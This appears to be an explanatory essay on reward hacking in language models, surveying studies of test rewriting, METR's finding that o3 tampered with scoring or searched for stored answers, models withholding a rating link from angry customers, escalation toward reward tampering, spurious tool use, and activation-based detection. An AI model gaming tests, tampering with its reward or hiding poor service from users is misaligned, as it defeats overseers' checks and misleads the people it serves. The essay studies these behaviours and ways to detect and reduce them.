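
The increase was nearly as large as the one from training only on cheating solutions with the prompt left in. One reader objected to that comparison because a model trained with the prompt may learn to cheat only when told to.

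The researchers considered two explanations. One is that training reinforced the reasoning in the honest solutions, a fifth of which pointed out that a test was wrong. The other is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a tendency from text written by a copy of itself, even when the text shows no sign of it. Subliminal learning should mostly fail between different models, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions. All of them cheated more when the prompt had been removed than when it had been kept, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation. It may still have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the increase was largest.

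A reader who had studied the same problem suggested that the honest answers did not outweigh the suspicious reasoning because the model already answered honestly most of the time, and that it had more to learn from the long reasoning about the tests, which was less familiar. This would also explain why models that often cheated before the same training became more honest after it.

The experiment covered one kind of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers don't think it explains why leading models cheat, because developers don't normally remove such a prompt before training.

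### Two things called reward hacking

"Reward hacking" refers to two different things that often occur together. In the first, a model exploits a misspecified training reward, and training reinforces behaviour that scores well but that the developers did not want. In the second, which some researchers call task gaming, a model cheats on a task set out in the prompt, for example by defeating the tests a user has supplied.

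| Case | Did a faulty reward reinforce it? | Does the model cheat on a stated task? |
|---|---|---|
| Lists submitted for train puzzles | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT's mentions of goblins | Yes | No |
| A chatbot that flatters users | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o-mini after training on honest solutions | No | Yes |

An observer can see task gaming in what a model does with a single prompt. To identify exploitation of a training reward, the observer must also know how the model's behaviour relates to the reward it trained on. For example, someone who sees ChatGPT mention a goblin cannot tell whether a reward favoured the word or the model picked it up from fantasy novels.

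If a faulty reward taught a model to cheat, developers can correct the reward and train again. That may not help if the model learned to cheat in some other way, because the reward may already be excellent. One speculative explanation is that a sound reward for solving hard problems teaches persistence, which leads the model to look for ways to appear successful when a task is impossible.

It also limits what the score question can settle, because people who test a finished model usually see only how it behaves after training.

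### Cheating with no reward to earn

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of advanced AI systems, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on software and AI research tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 sometimes interfered with the scoring or looked for a stored copy of the answer instead of doing the work. It did so in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. The behaviour was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of these tasks o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring program, or because the tasks were harder.

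The boat in CoastRunners had no information about what a race was for. A similar lack of information doesn't explain o3's cheating, because o3 can usually describe what a user wants. When METR asked it whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

Telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect on the task where METR tried it. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, o3 cheated in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 19 of 20 when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended. The difference could be chance. The model still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

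In a footnote, METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. It takes the cheating as evidence that o3 learned to cheat for reward on presumably similar tasks in training and carried the habit over. If so, the habit began with a misspecified objective and then generalized to METR's tasks. METR's inference is reasonable, but the experiment with honest solutions shows that training can also produce such a habit without rewarding it.

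On one of METR's tasks, o3 does seem to repeat a habit from training where it doesn't work. In many runs, it wrote code to read stored answers to some programming problems, as if they were within reach. No answers were stored, so the code could not help. METR still counted this as reward hacking because it seemed like something the model had learned from cheating in training. The behavior resembles that of the CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level even after the coin had moved. The difference is that running to the end had been harmless in training, whereas reading stored answers presumably never was.

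METR warns against simply penalising every case of cheating that a monitor detects, because such training also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring program and fixing them.

### How far the habit spreads

To look for the effects of reasoning training, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared earlier and later public versions of four models on eight tasks, five of which involved no programming. In one task, a customer-service model was supposed to give every customer a link for rating its work, and they measured whether it withheld the link from angry customers more often than from satisfied ones.

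In every pair, the version with more reinforcement learning exploited the tasks more often, with a relative increase of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% on programming tasks and 43% on the others. The training included mathematics and programming, so the models may have already met exploits like those in the programming tasks. Training is less likely to have rewarded a model for hiding a rating link, so the smaller increase on the other tasks suggests that something more general carried over.

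Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether this was a habit of exploiting or a general style of reasoning. They also note that the earlier versions were sometimes too weak to complete a task at all, so they had no opportunity to cheat. Some of the increase may therefore reflect greater ability. Specific instructions against each exploit worked better here than on METR's task. They reduced cheating, but did not eliminate it, in every leading model tested except one that rarely cheated to begin with.

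In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues investigated whether small exploits can grow into larger ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite the paper as an early demonstration that reinforcing some exploits can lead to worse ones. In their survey of reward hacking in large models, Wang and colleagues call this pattern escalation. They write that success at easy forms of gaming makes a model more likely to exploit its evaluator later, and sometimes leads it to tamper with its reward without any training on tampering. They also describe models that learned from demonstrations of low-stakes cheating and then cheated in new ways.

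This escalation is hard to put under a single label. The early reward was faulty because easy exploits earned more than honest work, but it did not single out tampering, which appeared only when the model met a new opportunity. Correcting the early rewards might prevent the whole sequence, whereas a better reward for the final task would not address how the model learned to tamper with it.

### Searching for no reason

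The two questions can have different answers for agents that use tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer questions using a web search tool and a programming tool. Of the 1,000 training questions, half were factual and typically needed a search, and half were mathematical and typically needed a calculation. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

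The researchers added an irrelevant cue to the factual questions, such as a tag that looked like a reference to a web index, then put the same cue on maths problems. With the web-index tag, the model searched the web on 40.1% of a set of school-level maths problems, compared with 0.9% without it.

They then varied how closely a different cue, an instruction about answer format, matched the need for a search. The table gives the percentage-point increase in searches on maths problems when the cue was present.

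| Training questions with the cue that were paired with search | Harder maths | School-level maths |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The habit appeared at 80% and above and almost disappeared at 70%. Yang and colleagues tested this threshold with only one cue and trained each version once, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere.

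Not every cue had this effect. When the researchers put programming cues on the maths questions, the model did not start using the programming tool for factual ones. The model had barely improved at maths during training, while its accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%. Programming cues on factual questions also had little effect, raising searches by at most 3.5 points. In these experiments, the model acquired the habit only when it had learned to use the tool well and the cue suited the tool. A more capable agent might therefore be more prone to these habits, although the experiments did not compare agents of different ability on the same task.

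When the cue appeared on every factual question and nowhere else, the rules "search if the question is factual" and "search if the cue is there" led to the same searches and earned the same reward. This is underdetermined generalization, and weakening the match between cue and question removed the habit of searching in response to the cue, as one would expect. But Yang and colleagues also removed the habit by changing the reward. They had another language model judge whether each tool use was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary use. The cue then raised searches on maths problems by at most 0.3 points.

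New feedback could separate two rules that agreed on every training question, probably because the model could answer some factual questions from memory. Suppose it can correctly answer 30% of them without searching, needs a search for the rest, and always answers correctly after searching.

| Rule for factual questions | Average reward without penalty | Average reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|
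| Search whenever the cue is present | 1 | 0.85 |
| Search only when necessary | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, a model scores the same whether it follows the cue or judges what the question needs. The penalty separates the two without any new training questions, because it scores a difference in behaviour that already existed. It might also have discouraged searching in general, which would be a simpler explanation for fewer searches on maths problems.

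One could call the original reward misspecified, because the developers cared about unnecessary searches and the reward didn't account for them. One could equally call it correct, because it was given only for right answers, and say that the training questions were too uniform. Both repairs worked, so the results don't favour either description.

### A direction for "shortcut"

If shortcut learning and specification gaming were the same thing inside a network, researchers might find an internal sign common to both. Wu and Tang looked for such signs in the two models that learned to rewrite their tests. For each of three concepts (taking shortcuts, deceiving, and being aware of an evaluation), they wrote 80 pairs of sentences that were similar except for the concept. They took the average difference in the network's internal activity between the two kinds of sentence as the direction for that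 concept, and could then measure how far any later answer lay along it.

As the models began to cheat, their answers moved along the shortcut direction. This direction separated cheating answers from others with an AUC of 0.97, where guessing would give 0.5. Directions for unrelated qualities such as wordiness and formality had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57. The answers moved only slightly along the deception direction. Along the direction for awareness of evaluation, they moved moderately in one model and hardly at all in the other.

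The researchers also used the shortcut direction in training, by reducing the reward for answers that lay far along it. This cut the share of test problems on which Phi-4-mini cheated from 99.9% to 24.9%, and Llama's share from 78.9% to 15.1%. Penalties based on an outside language model's judgment of whether each answer was cheating worked almost as well, lowering the rates to 31.6% and 23.6%.

These results suggest that, in two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, rewriting a test was internally more similar to taking a shortcut than to deceiving someone. They are weak evidence about larger models, which may be better at deceiving.

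These results also do not show that the cheating had the same basis as an image classifier's reliance on grass. The sentences that Wu and Tang used to define "shortcut" were about gaming a measure. One described closing customers' support requests without fixing their problems, because the measure of success counted closed requests. A direction built from such sentences would probably pick up cheating on tests, whether or not that cheating is related to misleading cues in photographs. A fairer test would build the direction from sentences about people misled by an unreliable cue, with no score to win, and check whether activation along it still rose when the models rewrote their tests.
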